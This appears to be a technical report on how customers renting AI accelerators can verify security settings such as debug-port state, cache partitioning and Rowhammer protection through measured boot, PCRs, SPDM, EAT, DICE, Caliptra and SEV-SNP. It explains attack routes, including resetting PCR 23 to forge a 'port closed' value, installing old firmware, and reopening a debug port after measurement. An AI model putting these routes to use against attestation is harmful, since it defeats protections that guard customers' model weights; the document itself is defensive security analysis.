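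A hostile operator already has administrator rights on the host, so the customer should worry more about an earlier step in the attack. The program corrupted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use, and could then read and write memory anywhere on the GPU. With ECC on, the researchers demonstrated this only on a card with a single tenant. Still, memory isolation depends on tables that are themselves stored in memory, so a device could correctly report that isolation is on while another tenant was altering those tables.

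The company in the running example has less reason for concern if it rents an H100. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built differently from GDDR6, and the researchers found no errors on the HBM cards they tested in 2026 or on the A100 in 2025. HBM has some built-in error correction, which may have hidden single errors. The researchers warned in 2025 that this correction makes attacks harder but not impossible. Both MIG and the confidential computing mode keep other tenants' data out of the memory banks that hold the customer's data, which blocks the kind of tampering shown in 2025.

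A customer who rents an A4000 or A5000 may be unable to turn on ECC. The researchers rented these cards from a cloud provider that gave them no option to enable it. An attestation report could at least show that ECC was off before the customer sent its data. A list of known flaws might not help, because according to OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, NVIDIA's guidance on the 2026 attack came without an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public register of security flaws. The sample description by Dhar and colleagues has a separate entry for Rowhammer protection, with the value "false". The customer decides whether to accept such a device, and may reasonably do so if no one else shares the chip.

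### Replacing firmware after start-up

An operator can also change an accelerator after it has passed its start-up checks. Dhar and colleagues point out that a hostile operating system or hypervisor may then reconfigure the device or write new firmware to it. Replacing firmware does change the device's code, but it belongs with the other settings because the start-up measurement stays the same, so the attestation report would describe firmware that no longer runs.

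Vendors cannot simply remove the ability to change firmware, because they need a way to install updates. Signature checks do not prevent an operator from installing an old, flawed version. The customer could then lose every protection the firmware was supposed to enforce, including memory isolation and accurate reporting of the debug port's status.

Dhar and colleagues require a device to start in a safe state and stay in it. In their design, the operator's management software cannot change the configuration of a job's machines after attestation is complete. The design also includes older accelerators that have no security monitor. A separate piece of trusted hardware, the security controller, sits between these devices and the rest of the data center. It resets each device to its factory configuration before a new job and checks all of the device's traffic. The operator can still reset such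 a device during a job, but according to the 2022 preprint, this reveals nothing because it erases the customer's data.

### When a setting can change

How a customer can check a setting depends on how long its value lasts. Some security properties are part of the hardware, such as the type of memory, the error correction built into HBM, and the presence of a filter between cores, so no operator can change them with a command. For these properties, a certificate showing that the chip is a genuine example of a particular model and the vendor's description of that model provide most of the evidence a customer needs.

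Even so, two chips of the same model may not be equally safe. Lin and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that vulnerability to Rowhammer can vary from chip to chip. A certificate can show which kind of memory a card has, but not how vulnerable that card's memory is to Rowhammer.

Other settings are fixed from start-up until the next reset. The division of cores in the Ascend design works this way, and so does the debug state in ACAI if nothing can reopen the debug port later. The device can record these values as it starts, much as it records a measurement of its firmware. The customer also needs to know that only a reset can change them, and that a reset would destroy any keys and weights on the device. Otherwise the operator could restart the machine with the port open and find the weights still in memory.

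The hardest settings to check are those that the operator can change while the customer's program is running. They include MIG partition sizes, reconfigurable caches, and firmware that the host can replace at any time. Suppose the customer receives a report at nine o'clock showing that the cache is private, and releases its model key. If the operator switches the cache to shared at ten, the report is still genuine but no longer describes the chip's settings, and the customer's weights are already on the chip.

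The company could ask for a new report every few minutes. Each would show the current value, provided the device reads the setting again instead of repeating what it recorded at start-up. But the operator could still change the setting just after one report and restore it before the next, and more frequent reports would only shorten the time it could stay changed without being detected.

Locking the settings gives stronger protection. The device refuses changes while the customer's job runs, or accepts them only after erasing the customer's data, and its report shows that the lock is on. This gives the operator less freedom to manage its machines, because it can't resize a partition to make room for another customer. Dhar and colleagues accept this limit and fix each job's resources at the start. They say their design could allow a job to add another GPU later, but only after a new attestation.

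Whether an operator can turn off a protection depends on the chip. Error correction is built into the H100's memory, while on an A6000 it is an option that software can turn off. A customer who wants to rely on a property therefore has to know how the device implements it before deciding what would count as proof.

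## How does measured boot turn a security setting into evidence?

An accelerator's firmware can read the state of its debug port, but a remote customer sees only what comes back through the operator's network. The device therefore has to record the state where later software cannot rewrite it, and sign the record. Measured boot already uses platform configuration registers (PCRs) to do this for code hashes. In their 2022 preprint, Dhar and colleagues use the same registers to record settings.

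### How a register keeps its record

On a PC, the PCRs are inside the TPM. Each holds a single value as long as the output of the hash function in use, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to *extend* the register, which means hashing the register's present contents together with a new value and keeping the result:

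PCR_new = H(PCR_old || value)

H is the hash function, and the sign || joins two strings end to end.

Suppose a register starts at zero, as most of a PC's registers do. The machine's first code extends it with *a*, the hash of the bootloader. The bootloader then extends it with *b*, the hash of the operating system's kernel. The register goes through three values:

- at start-up: 0
- after the first measurement: H(0 || a)
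- after the second measurement: H(H(0 || a) || b)

The final value depends on both components and their order. If the kernel had come first, the register would have ended at H(H(0 || b) || a) instead. Extending a register twice with the same value also changes it twice. A single register can represent any number of measurements this way without getting longer.

Suppose the bootloader has been tampered with and has the hash *m*. By the time it runs, the register already holds H(0 || m). To go undetected, the bootloader would need a string *x* for which H(H(0 || m) || x) equals the value the verifier expects. Nobody knows a practical way to find one, and brute force would take about 2^256 attempts with SHA-256. Restarting the machine would clear the register, but the first code would then measure the bootloader again.

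A verifier who receives only the final value can't recover the individual measurements from it, so if the value is unfamiliar, any of the components might be responsible. According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide from the open-source project behind the start-up firmware of many PCs, firmware must therefore also record its PCR measurements in an event log. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, extends it with each logged measurement in order, and compares the result with the register's actual value. The log can be stored in ordinary memory that the operator controls, because a changed, missing or reordered measurement would produce a different result.

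Some log entries lack this protection. TianoCore describes a type of informational entry that firmware can add without extending a register, for example to show which version of the specification it follows. If a device recorded the state of its debug port only in such an entry, the operator could edit the entry and the log would still match the registers.

A *quote* is a signed statement of what the TPM's registers hold. To request one, the verifier selects registers and sends a challenge. The TPM hashes the contents of those registers together, then signs the result and the challenge with a key that never leaves the chip. The machine sends back the quote and the log. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, recomputes the registers from the log, and checks that their hash matches the one in the quote. It can rely on the individual measurements in the log only after these checks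 pass.

The TPM accepts any string of the right length as the extended value, not only a hash of code, so the people who write the firmware can decide what a particular string stands for.

### Recording the state of the debug port

Dhar and colleagues first considered software-based attestation, which does not use protected registers. The verifier typically asks the device to compute a checksum over its own memory within a time limit. The researchers rejected this approach because most such schemes are for simple devices without security hardware, like wireless sensors, and the schemes suit firmware far simpler than an accelerator's. Earlier research had also shown that malicious code could evade them.

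Instead, their example uses a few lines of firmware code that run during start-up. The code checks whether the debug port is enabled. If the port is disabled, the code extends PCR 23 with one fixed value, and if the port is enabled, it extends PCR 23 with another. The preprint shows only the first digits of the two values, so call them *c* for closed and *o* for open. If the register starts at zero, it ends at one of two values:

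- port closed: C = H(0 || c)
- port open: O = H(0 || o)

The strings *c* and *o* are labels that the vendor chooses in advance, not measurements, and they don't have to be secret. The customer looks for C in the signed quote and withholds its key if it finds anything else. The vendor can keep the same labels across firmware updates, so C can stay the same even though the firmware's hash changes with each update.

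The firmware needs a label for an open port even though the customer accepts only C. If the firmware extended the register only when the port was closed, an open port would leave the register at zero, and software that ran later could extend it with *c* and produce C. Because the firmware extends the register with *o* when the port is open, the register already holds O before any other software runs. Getting from O to C would require a string *x* for which H(O || x) equals C, which is as hard to find as the string the tampered bootloader needed.

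This protection fails if later software can return the register to zero.

### Which registers can software reset?

On a PC, software can reset PCR 23. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of the rules for TPMs in PCs, requires at least 24 registers, numbered 0 to 23, with rules that vary by register. It also defines five "localities", which indicate what kind of component sent the TPM a command. An ordinary operating system normally uses locality 0.

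Registers 0 to 15 record the normal start-up, and no command can reset them. Registers 17 to 22 are for launching a fresh operating system on a machine that is already running, and only the more privileged localities can reset them. The profile labels register 23 "Application Specific" and allows resets from localities 0 to 3. It also leaves the password for every register empty, so the software doesn't need a secret. Arch Linux's manual page for *tpm2_pcrreset*, the command that resets registers, uses register 23 as its first example.

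On a PC, software with access to the TPM could therefore defeat the debug-port check by resetting PCR 23 to zero and extending it with *c*. The TPM would then sign the value C even though the port was open. The signature would be genuine, because the TPM signs whatever value the register holds and keeps no record of how it got there.

Whether the same weakness exists on an accelerator depends on what can send commands to its security chip. If only the device's security monitor can, the operator cannot send the reset command. If the operator's driver can too, the check needs a register that no command can reset. The preprint does not discuss resets or which software could reach the chip. For their prototype, Dhar and colleagues connected a commercial security chip (they cite an Infineon TPM) to a simulated accelerator. An accelerator's vendor could follow different rules from those for PCs,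 so a customer would have to ask which rules apply.

The preprint doesn't explain why it uses PCR 23, but one advantage is that start-up firmware normally doesn't use this register, so its final value depends only on the property. If the firmware added its label to a register that also held code measurements, every code update would change the final value. An otherwise unused register from 0 to 15 would avoid both problems.

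Another difference is that, under the Trusted Computing Group's profile, a TPM restores registers 0 to 15 when a machine wakes from a low-power state, but not register 23. Firmware that recorded a property in register 23 would have to check it again after waking.

### Several properties in one register

An accelerator has several settings that matter to a customer, and giving each its own register would soon use up the available registers. Dhar and colleagues therefore propose hierarchical property-based attestation, in which the firmware checks several properties during start-up and extends the same register after each check.

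Suppose the firmware checks the debug port and then the cache, and has the labels *p* for a partitioned cache and *s* for a shared one. After the first check the register holds C or O. After the second it holds one of four values:

- port closed, cache partitioned: H(C || p)
- port closed, cache shared: H(C || s)
- port open, cache partitioned: H(O || p)
- port open, cache shared: H(O || s)

The possible settings form a tree with two branches at each check, and each path ends in a different value. The preprint's illustration also has four end points. The vendor supplies a list of approved end values, and the customer checks the value in the quote against it. A company that needs both protections accepts only H(C || p). A company that has the whole chip to itself and cares only about the debug port also accepts H(C || s).

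When several customers share a chip, each customer's portion inherits the properties of the whole device. A customer can then add settings for its own portion before its program starts.

The firmware has to check the properties in a fixed order, because the order affects the end value. If one firmware version checked the port first and another checked the cache first, the vendor would have to list eight end values for the same four combinations. The end value also depends on the hash function, so a vendor whose devices used two hash functions would need a list for each. For example, in the Trusted Computing Group's 2024 edition of the PC profile, a TPM that keeps only one set of registers uses SHA-256 by default, while the 2025 draft changes the default to SHA-384.

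The list also grows with the number of properties, as it does when a device hashes its settings. The seven yes-or-no entries in the preprint's sample description give up to 2^7 = 128 end values if all seven can vary independently. A customer who cares about only three entries would accept 2^4 = 16 of these values, one for each combination of the other four entries.

In practice, fewer than 128 end values may be possible. The two entries about a shared cache have three sensible combinations instead of four, because a device without such a cache can't isolate tenants in it. This reduces the total to 3 × 2^5 = 96. If the chip's design fixes four of the seven properties, only 2^3 = 8 end values remain for that model.

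Keeping properties and firmware in separate registers further reduces the number of reference values the customer needs. Suppose the customer accepts four firmware versions and 16 combinations of settings. A single register covering both would require 4 × 16 = 64 reference values. Separate registers would require 4 + 16 = 20, and each new firmware version would add one value instead of 16.

An event log would shorten the list again. Seven properties with two labels each make only 14 labels, and a verifier could look up each one separately after checking that the log matched the register. The preprint does not describe a log for its scheme and relies on the vendor's list of end values.

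The preprint describes the chain of properties as starting from the customer's challenge, which is hard to reconcile with that list. A fresh challenge at the start would change every end value, so the vendor could not list them in advance. The scheme also runs while the device boots, which may be long before a customer sends a challenge. The rest of the design makes sense if the register starts from a fixed value and the device includes the challenge only when it signs its report.

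### The job manifest and the sample report

The job's manifest, which the programmer signs, lists the customer's requirements. The preprint's example manifest specifies a processor with two cores and 256 megabytes of memory, and an AI accelerator with 20 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. The processor's policy is "no-HT", which presumably means that two programs may not run on one core at the same time. The accelerator's policies require isolated memory and a partitioned cache.

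The verifier sends a separate challenge for each device. The security monitor on the host's processor passes the accelerator's challenge to the accelerator, collects its report, and returns it to the verifier with the processor's own report. Dhar and colleagues give an example of the accelerator's role in this exchange.

It begins with a device identifier, a public key, the manufacturer, the firmware version and the device type. The verifier can check the identifier and the firmware version against a revocation list that the manufacturer signs. The public key protects what the customer sends next. For each share of a device, the customer generates a key pair and combines it with that share's public key to derive a secret that only the customer and that share have. The customer then uses the secret to encrypt its data, the command to start, and another key that lets the job's devices communicate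 with each other. The operator's management software delivers this message but can't read it.

The security properties come next. The preprint gives only their names and values, but its design suggests what most of them mean.

| Entry | Value in the sample | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| debug | false | Debugging is off |
| coreIsolation | true | Cores working on different jobs cannot interfere with each other |
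| privateCache | true | Tenants have caches of their own |
| sharedCache | false | The device has no cache that tenants share |
| sharedCacheIsolation | false | The device does not partition a shared cache |
| sharedMemoryIsolation | true | Tenants cannot reach each other's data in device memory |
| rowHammerMitigation | false | The device has no protection against Rowhammer |

The manifest's policies don't use the same names as the report's seven entries, so somebody has to define how each policy translates into values of those entries. For example, the manifest requires "cachePartitioned", which isn't an entry in the report. Software that matched it to "sharedCacheIsolation" would wrongly reject the sample device.

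It is also unclear from the sample where the entries come from. A comment describes them as the properties from the manifest. If the device only copied the customer's requirements into its report, the entries would prove nothing, and the evidence would have to come from the PCRs, which record what the firmware found when it checked.

The report lists register values for PCR 0, PCR 1 and PCR 23. On a PC, PCR 0 holds measurements of the start-up firmware and PCR 1 holds those of its configuration, but the preprint does not specify their role on an accelerator. PCR 23 holds the property value. The sample shows four hexadecimal digits for each register, whereas a SHA-256 value would have 64.

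After the registers, the report contains a "policy quote", details of the device's shares, a "firmware quote" and a certificate. The preprint does not define the two quotes. Judging by their names, the policy quote is a signature over the properties and the firmware quote is a signature over the firmware's measurements. The certificate would link the signing key to the manufacturer. The report has no field for the challenge, so the quotes would have to include it, as a TPM's quote does. Otherwise, an operator could present an old report.

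With these fields, the company in the running example could check an accelerator as follows:

1. It follows the certificate to the manufacturer and checks the signatures and the challenge.
2. It compares the firmware's measurements with the versions it accepts.
3. It looks up the value of PCR 23 in the vendor's list to find out which properties the firmware recorded, and checks that the seven entries agree with them.
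4. It compares the properties with the manifest's policies, and the cores and memory with the amounts it requested.

The sample report would fail the last step for the sample manifest because the manifest requires 16 gigabytes of accelerator memory, and the share in the report has only 128 megabytes. The examples evidently illustrate the format and don't describe the same job. Their values are placeholders, since the public key and the firmware quote have the same digits.

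### Why the firmware's hash is still necessary

PCR 23 shows the device's true state only if the firmware records that state correctly. If an operator installed firmware that always extended the register with *c*, whether the port was open or closed, the security chip would still sign the value C, and the report would look exactly like one from a safe device.

The company therefore has to identify the firmware before it can interpret the property value. It needs to know from PCR 0, or wherever the device keeps its code measurements, that a particular firmware version started, and it needs good reason to believe that this version writes *c* only when the port is closed. If PCR 23 then holds C, the company can conclude that the port was closed when the firmware checked it. The company needs both the firmware's hash and C, because any program with access to the register could have produced C,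 and the hash doesn't show how the operator had set the port.

The firmware can't reliably measure itself, because tampered firmware could record the hash of the genuine version. The code that runs before it has to take the measurement, and this chain of measurements starts at the root of trust. This form of property-based attestation adds a register to measured boot and leaves the rest unchanged.

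It also makes the list of accepted firmware more demanding. An older version may carry the vendor's valid signature and have no known flaws, yet not perform the check. It would leave PCR 23 at zero, so later software with access to the register could write *c* itself. The customer's list must therefore contain only versions that perform the check, and somebody has to establish that the check works in each one.

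The code measurements and the property value must also come from the same start-up. A single TPM quote can ensure this by covering both PCR 0 and PCR 23. The preprint's sample has separate quotes for firmware and policy. Putting the same challenge in both would show that both are recent, but the device could have restarted between them. The verifier would need a further link between the two quotes, and the preprint does not describe one.

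### What the researchers tested

Dhar and colleagues added protections to a simulated AI accelerator and report average overheads of about 12% during job setup and about 1% during inference. Most of the overhead comes from encryption and access checks. These figures do not measure the overhead of property-based attestation.

The simulator modeled the timing of a core from Huawei's Ascend accelerator. Simulating one second of the accelerator's work took about 20,000 seconds, or five and a half hours. The researchers ran six image models on it, with and without the added protections.

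Loading ResNet-34, an image-recognition model of about 105 megabytes, took 8.20 milliseconds without protection and 9.31 milliseconds with it, an increase of 13.5%. The extra time went into decrypting the model and checking that nobody had altered it in transit. This delay occurs once per job, during setup.

The inference overhead is less certain. The preprint's introduction gives an average of about 1%, but the twelve runs in its results average about 1.7%. At least one of the printed percentages also looks wrong. ResNet-34 took 11.76 milliseconds to process 16 images without protection and 11.82 with it, an increase of about 0.5%, but the preprint prints 0.05%. The overhead is small by any of these figures.

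Encryption increased the time needed to send 16 ImageNet images to the accelerator from about 1.7 milliseconds to 7.3. The researchers leave this transfer time out of the inference time because the accelerator can receive the next batch while it works on the current one. That hides the delay as long as the computation takes longer than the transfer, as it did here.

The researchers built an attestation unit around the security chip, but they do not separately report how long it took to extend a register, sign a report or check one. The hashing should take almost no time. With SHA-256, each extend hashes 64 bytes, so seven properties require 7 × 64 = 448 bytes, compared with the 105 megabytes of ResNet-34. A separate security chip may still be slow to respond, and that delay would have to be measured. The preprint also reports no test in which a verifier rejected a device that had started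 with its debug port open.

The version that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024 omits the property scheme, including the PCR 23 example and the tree of properties, without explanation. The text still describes a manifest that lists the security properties a job requires, but the sample manifest lists only the type and amount of hardware, not the policies for isolated memory and a partitioned cache.

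Each accelerator with its own protection must produce a signed report that includes its configuration, but the paper does not specify the configuration's format. In a prototype of a protected storage drive, a commercial security chip measured the drive's firmware as it started and signed the resulting PCR values. For the attestation tests, the researchers collected about 245 kilobytes of signed start-up records from virtual machines and devices, using software TPMs. They again did not report how long the process took. The AI accelerator in their workload tests represented an older device that cannot attest itself, so the security controller would reset it to its factory settings instead of requesting a report.

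## Which standard report formats have a place for debug state and configuration?

A device can report a security setting only if the report format has a field for it. Dhar and colleagues could choose their own labels for the debug port because they designed both the device and the checks, but a customer who rents accelerators from several vendors needs fields that mean the same thing on every chip. Standards bodies have defined such fields for debug state. They leave most other settings to the vendors, and none of the formats below has a field for cache partitioning.

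### Measurement types in SPDM

A device inside a computer, such as a GPU or a network card, can use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to prove its identity to the host and report its measurements. DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, develops SPDM. Its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4.0, and ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) has since made the SPDM specifications an international standard.

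The host asks for measurements and sends a random number. The device replies with numbered blocks, each holding one measurement, and signs the exchange if the host requested a signature. Every block has a type, which tells the verifier what the device measured:

| Type | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code in read-only memory | Hash or readable data |
| 1 | Firmware that can change | Hash or readable data |
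| 2 | Hardware configuration | Hash or readable data |
| 3 | Firmware configuration | Hash or readable data |
| 4 | Manifest in a free format | Hash or readable data |
| 5 | Debug and device mode | Always readable |
| 6 | Firmware version number | Normally readable |
| 7 | Firmware security version number | Normally readable |
| 8 | Value built up by extending, as in a PCR | Always a hash |
| 9 | Information with no bearing on security | Always readable |
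| 10 | Manifest with a header naming whoever defined its format | Readable, and usually also available as a hash |

Code-hash attestation needs only types 0 and 1. Types 2 and 3 report hardware and firmware configuration separately from code, so a verifier can accept several firmware versions without listing every combination of version and settings. Hardware configuration includes straps (circuit-board connections that select a chip's options when it starts), and firmware configuration includes policies that someone can change without replacing the firmware.

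Type 7 holds the security version number, which vendors typically raise when they fix a serious flaw, so a customer can require "at least 5" instead of listing the hashes of every acceptable release. Type 8 could carry the property register that Dhar and colleagues proposed, but the verifier would still need the vendor's list of end values to interpret it.

For types 2 and 3, the vendor decides whether the customer sees the settings or only a hash. The host can request readable data, but the device may send a hash instead if the data is confidential or the message would be too long. Even a readable entry may contain little information. For example, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers a network adapter whose readable firmware-configuration entry contains a version number, while the platform's firmware configuration appears only as a hash.

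DMTF lets vendors put any measurement they like in SPDM blocks 1 to 239, so a verifier can't rely on the number to identify what a block contains. Block 12 might be a firmware hash on one device and a group of settings on another. DMTF reserves block 253 for a manifest that describes the other blocks, and block 254 for debug and device mode. A verifier can therefore request block 254 from any SPDM device that supports it and know how to read the result.

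### Five bits about debugging

The debug and device mode entry has four fields of 32 bits each. Two describe the device's stage of life: manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return to the maker for repair, or decommissioned. The other two describe debugging and so far use five bits:

- bit 0: non-invasive debugging is active
- bit 1: invasive debugging is active
- bit 2: non-invasive debugging has been active since the last reset
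- bit 3: invasive debugging has been active since the last reset
- bit 4: invasive debugging has been active at least once since the device left manufacturing mode

Non-invasive debugging usually means observing a chip as it runs, for example by recording a trace, while invasive debugging lets an engineer stop the chip or change its contents. A company protecting model weights should check for both, because reading the weights is enough to steal them.

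The fields come in pairs because a device may not be able to report every state. A 1 in the first field means that the device can report the corresponding state, and a 1 in the same position in the second field means that the state is true. A 0 in the second field therefore shows that the state is false only if the first field has a 1 in that position.

Suppose the company in the running example requires that nobody has debugged the accelerator since its last reset. It needs bits 0 to 3 to be 1 in the first field and 0 in the second. A device might return the following, with bit 4 on the left:

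- states it can report: 00011
- states that are true: 00000

This device can report whether debugging is active now, and debugging is inactive. The zeros for bits 2 and 3 carry no information, because the device keeps no record of earlier debugging. A verifier that read only the second line would wrongly take those zeros as proof that the port had stayed closed.

The entry may also be out of date. Some SPDM devices can't take new measurements on request, and DMTF requires a reset before such a device can provide fresh ones. If such a device recorded its debug state at start-up and software later opened the port, the device could keep reporting that debugging was inactive, with a valid signature and the customer's own challenge.

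### How firmly is the port closed?

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a general format for signed statements, called claims, about a device. A device can use it for evidence, and a verifier can use it to pass on its results. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published in 2025 as RFC 9711, defines a debug-status claim with five values:

| Value | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enabled | At least one debug facility is on, including the manufacturer's own diagnostics |
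| 1 | Disabled | All debug facilities are off now, but may have been on earlier and may come on again |
| 2 | Disabled since boot | All have been off since the device started |
| 3 | Disabled permanently | As above, and only the manufacturer can ever turn one on |
| 4 | Disabled fully and permanently | Nobody can ever turn one on |

Each value from 2 upward includes the guarantees of the disabled levels below it, so a customer can write a simple rule such as "2 or higher".

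The difference between 1 and 2 matters because measured boot records code only when it starts. Suppose an operator starts an accelerator with approved firmware, opens the debug port, changes the security monitor in memory and closes the port again. The firmware's start-up hash still matches and "disabled" is true, but the hash no longer identifies the running monitor. "Disabled since boot" would be false. A customer with good reason to believe a report of "disabled since boot" can rule out the debug port as a way of altering the firmware after its measurement.

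Neither value rules out a later change, so the operator may still be able to open the port once the weights are on the chip. Values 3 and 4 do cover the rest of a long job, except that value 3, "disabled permanently", still allows the manufacturer access. If a cloud provider designs its own accelerators, it is both operator and manufacturer, so value 3 leaves debug access with the party the customer wanted to exclude. A careful customer can notice this because the claim has to come with an identifier for the manufacturer.

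SPDM can show that somebody used invasive debugging on a chip, even years ago, which no value of the EAT debug claim reveals. However, it has no bit for EAT's assurance that nobody will be able to turn debugging on later. A verifier can translate SPDM's "inactive now and since the last reset" into EAT's "disabled since boot" if the bits cover all of the chip's debug facilities, but it can't derive EAT values 3 or 4 from the SPDM bits alone.

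The IETF made the debug claim impossible to extend so that every recipient would understand it. A vendor with a more complicated port can describe it in an additional claim of its own. The definition covers physical ports, diagnostic hardware built into the chip, and privileged software that lets someone inspect memory across the system.

An accelerator is only one part of a server, and EAT can describe each part in its own submodule. Submodules inherit nothing from the token that contains them. If a server's token contains "disabled since boot" for the server as a whole, the recipient must not assume that this covers the accelerator. The accelerator's submodule has to include its own debug claim, even when a single debug port serves the entire machine. When the accelerator has its own signing key, the server can include the accelerator's signed token inside its own, which binds the two together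 so that an attacker can't swap in a good report from a different accelerator.

A missing debug claim means only that the device did not report its debug status. EAT lets a device omit the claim, but industries can set stricter rules, called profiles. The Open Compute Project, in which large data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, has a profile that requires the debug claim, a nonce and a profile identifier. An IETF draft defines a profile for devices that a host assigns to a confidential virtual machine, which is closer to the case of a rented accelerator. This profile covers evidence about the state of both firmware and configuration.

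Another EAT claim works like a property. It is true if the device booted with software that its manufacturer authorized. The recipient learns this without seeing a hash or version number, as the critics of 2004 wanted. However, the claim would also be true for an old, flawed release that the manufacturer had once approved.

### Different keys in debug mode

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) makes a device's keys depend on the state in which it starts. The Trusted Computing Group designed it for components that have no access to a TPM. Each device has a unique secret that only the DICE step can read. When the device starts, this step measures the first code, combines the measurement with the secret, blocks further access to the secret and passes the result to the code. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives this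 as one way to do it:

derived secret = H(device secret || H(first code))

If someone replaces the first code, the new code receives a different derived secret and can't recover the old one. Under the requirements, device makers may include hardware state and configuration in the calculation, but they don't have to.

Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, from a Google project for embedded software, fills in the details. It uses five inputs: the code, the configuration, the authority whose signatures the device accepts, a mode, and an optional hidden value. The first three and the last take up 64 bytes each, and the mode takes one byte, with four possible values:

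- 0: not configured
- 1: normal
- 2: debug
- 3: recovery

The device hashes all 257 bytes together and uses the hash and its secret to derive a new secret, from which it generates a key pair. Changing the mode from 1 to 2 changes a single byte of the input, but the resulting keys have no recognizable relationship to the old ones. The process can repeat at each stage of start-up, with each stage's secret feeding into the next, so a different mode early on changes every later key.

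At each stage, the device issues a certificate for the new public key. The certificate must contain the mode and the configuration in readable form, so the customer does not have to infer the mode from the key. If the configuration input is a hash, the certificate must also include the original data. An operator who starts a device in debug mode therefore gets a certificate with mode 2. Showing the customer an old certificate with mode 1 would not help, because the device no longer has the matching private key.

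The mode also protects stored data. The profile lets a device derive a second secret, used to encrypt data, from only the authority, the mode and the hidden value. A routine patch changes the code but none of these inputs, so the secret stays the same and the owner can still decrypt the data. This avoids the problem with sealed data that critics of the TPM raised in 2004. But if someone restarts the device in debug mode, it derives a different secret and can't decrypt what it stored in normal mode.

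The Trusted Computing Group's hardware rules are stricter about a debug port that is open at start-up. While debugging is enabled, the hardware must either withhold the device secret or supply an unrelated value, such as all zeros. The device then can't produce the keys that its manufacturer certified, so a verifier can't trace its certificates back to the manufacturer. A review for Microsoft by the security consultancy NCC Group (2023) included a similar goal, that certificates a device issues under debug should not link back to its vendor-signed identity.

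These protections depend on the device's state when it derives its keys. The rules allow software that runs after the DICE step to enable debugging, and by then the device may already hold normal-mode keys. The Trusted Computing Group largely leaves it to the manufacturer to protect the derived secret, and warns that others may be able to impersonate a device that leaks it. Mode 1 in a certificate therefore means something closer to "the port was closed at boot" than to "disabled since boot".

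Even the meaning of mode 1 can vary. Pigweed describes it as normal operation under a secure configuration, which "may mean, for example" that debug ports are off and that the device checks signatures on its software. A customer who needs more detail can look at the configuration, where an optional convention assigns one byte to debug ports, with a bit for each port or feature. Each implementer decides what each bit stands for, so the customer can see that something is open but needs the vendor's documentation to find out what.

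The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, defines certificate formats for DICE evidence. The main format has flags to indicate that a device is not configured, not secure, in recovery or in debug mode, and a field for vendor-specific information.

### The states that Caliptra records

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers can build into processors and accelerators for data centers. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), a group that develops open-source hardware, released version 2.0 of its specification in July 2025. Caliptra has PCRs of its own, and its boot code extends them with three security states as well as with measurements of code:

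- the chip's lifecycle stage, which is unprovisioned, manufacturing or production
- whether debugging is locked
- whether the check against old firmware is disabled

The lifecycle stage matters because a chip left in its manufacturing state may accept commands that a production chip would reject. For example, the CHIPS Alliance documentation for the boot code describes a fuse value for unlocking debugging during manufacturing. The fuses hold only a hash of the unlocking secret, so reading them does not reveal the secret.

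The third state concerns anti-rollback protection, which stops a device from loading firmware older than a minimum security version. One group of fuses stores that version, and a separate one-bit fuse turns the check off. The anti-rollback state matters more to a customer who accepts any firmware signed by the vendor, because a customer who compares firmware hashes will notice an outdated version at the next attestation anyway.

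Because a PCR holds only a hash, the verifier needs a log or a list of expected values to learn that debugging was locked.

Caliptra can also work with the other formats. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's DICE interface can sign on behalf of an SPDM component elsewhere on the chip. The customer could then receive a readable SPDM debug entry signed with a key that depends on the chip's start-up state.

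### Older examples from PCs and processors

PC firmware has recorded some security settings in PCRs for years. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets the rules. As TianoCore explains, firmware uses PCR 7 for configuration that affects the security of start-up and PCR 1 for other configuration.

Much of PCR 7 concerns Secure Boot. The firmware measures the keys it trusts and its lists of approved and forbidden signatures. A customer can therefore tell whether the machine accepts software from the expected signers, which a hash of the operating system alone would not show.

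PCR 7 also records certain protections when they are off. One example is protection against direct memory access (DMA), through which a device plugged into the PC could read or change its memory. Another is firmware debugging. The source code of iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network, contains the standard text for the log entry, "UEFI Debug Mode". (UEFI is the standard for PC start-up firmware.)

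For these two settings, the firmware adds an entry only in the unsafe case. The scheme by Dhar and colleagues needed a label for each case because software that ran later could have added a missing "port closed" label. In PCR 7, the absence of an entry indicates the safe state, and later software can't remove an entry because no command resets that register.

The weakness of this approach is that a missing log entry could mean either that debugging was off or that the manufacturer's firmware never performs the check. The verifier has to identify the firmware from its hash to tell the difference.

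AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor feature that protects confidential virtual machines, puts its settings directly in the signed report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the report, and IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, lists the flags in its policy field. They include:

- whether the virtual machine may run with simultaneous multithreading, in which two programs share one processor core
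- whether a migration agent, which helps move the virtual machine to another computer, is allowed
- whether debugging is allowed
- whether the virtual machine must stay on a single processor socket
- whether memory attached through CXL, a link for external devices, is allowed
- whether the machine must use a particular mode of memory encryption

The host supplies this policy when it starts the virtual machine. The processor's security firmware copies the policy into the report and enforces it for as long as the virtual machine runs. A hostile host can choose a bad policy, but it can't hide the choice or change it afterwards.

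The flags describe what the host is permitted to do. If they allow debugging, the customer should assume that the host can read the virtual machine's memory, even if it hasn't done so yet. If they forbid it, the customer is assured that debugging is off and will stay off, whereas a report that debugging is inactive would cover only the present. As with Intel's SGX, the customer has to check the flags separately, because the measurement of the virtual machine's contents doesn't include them.

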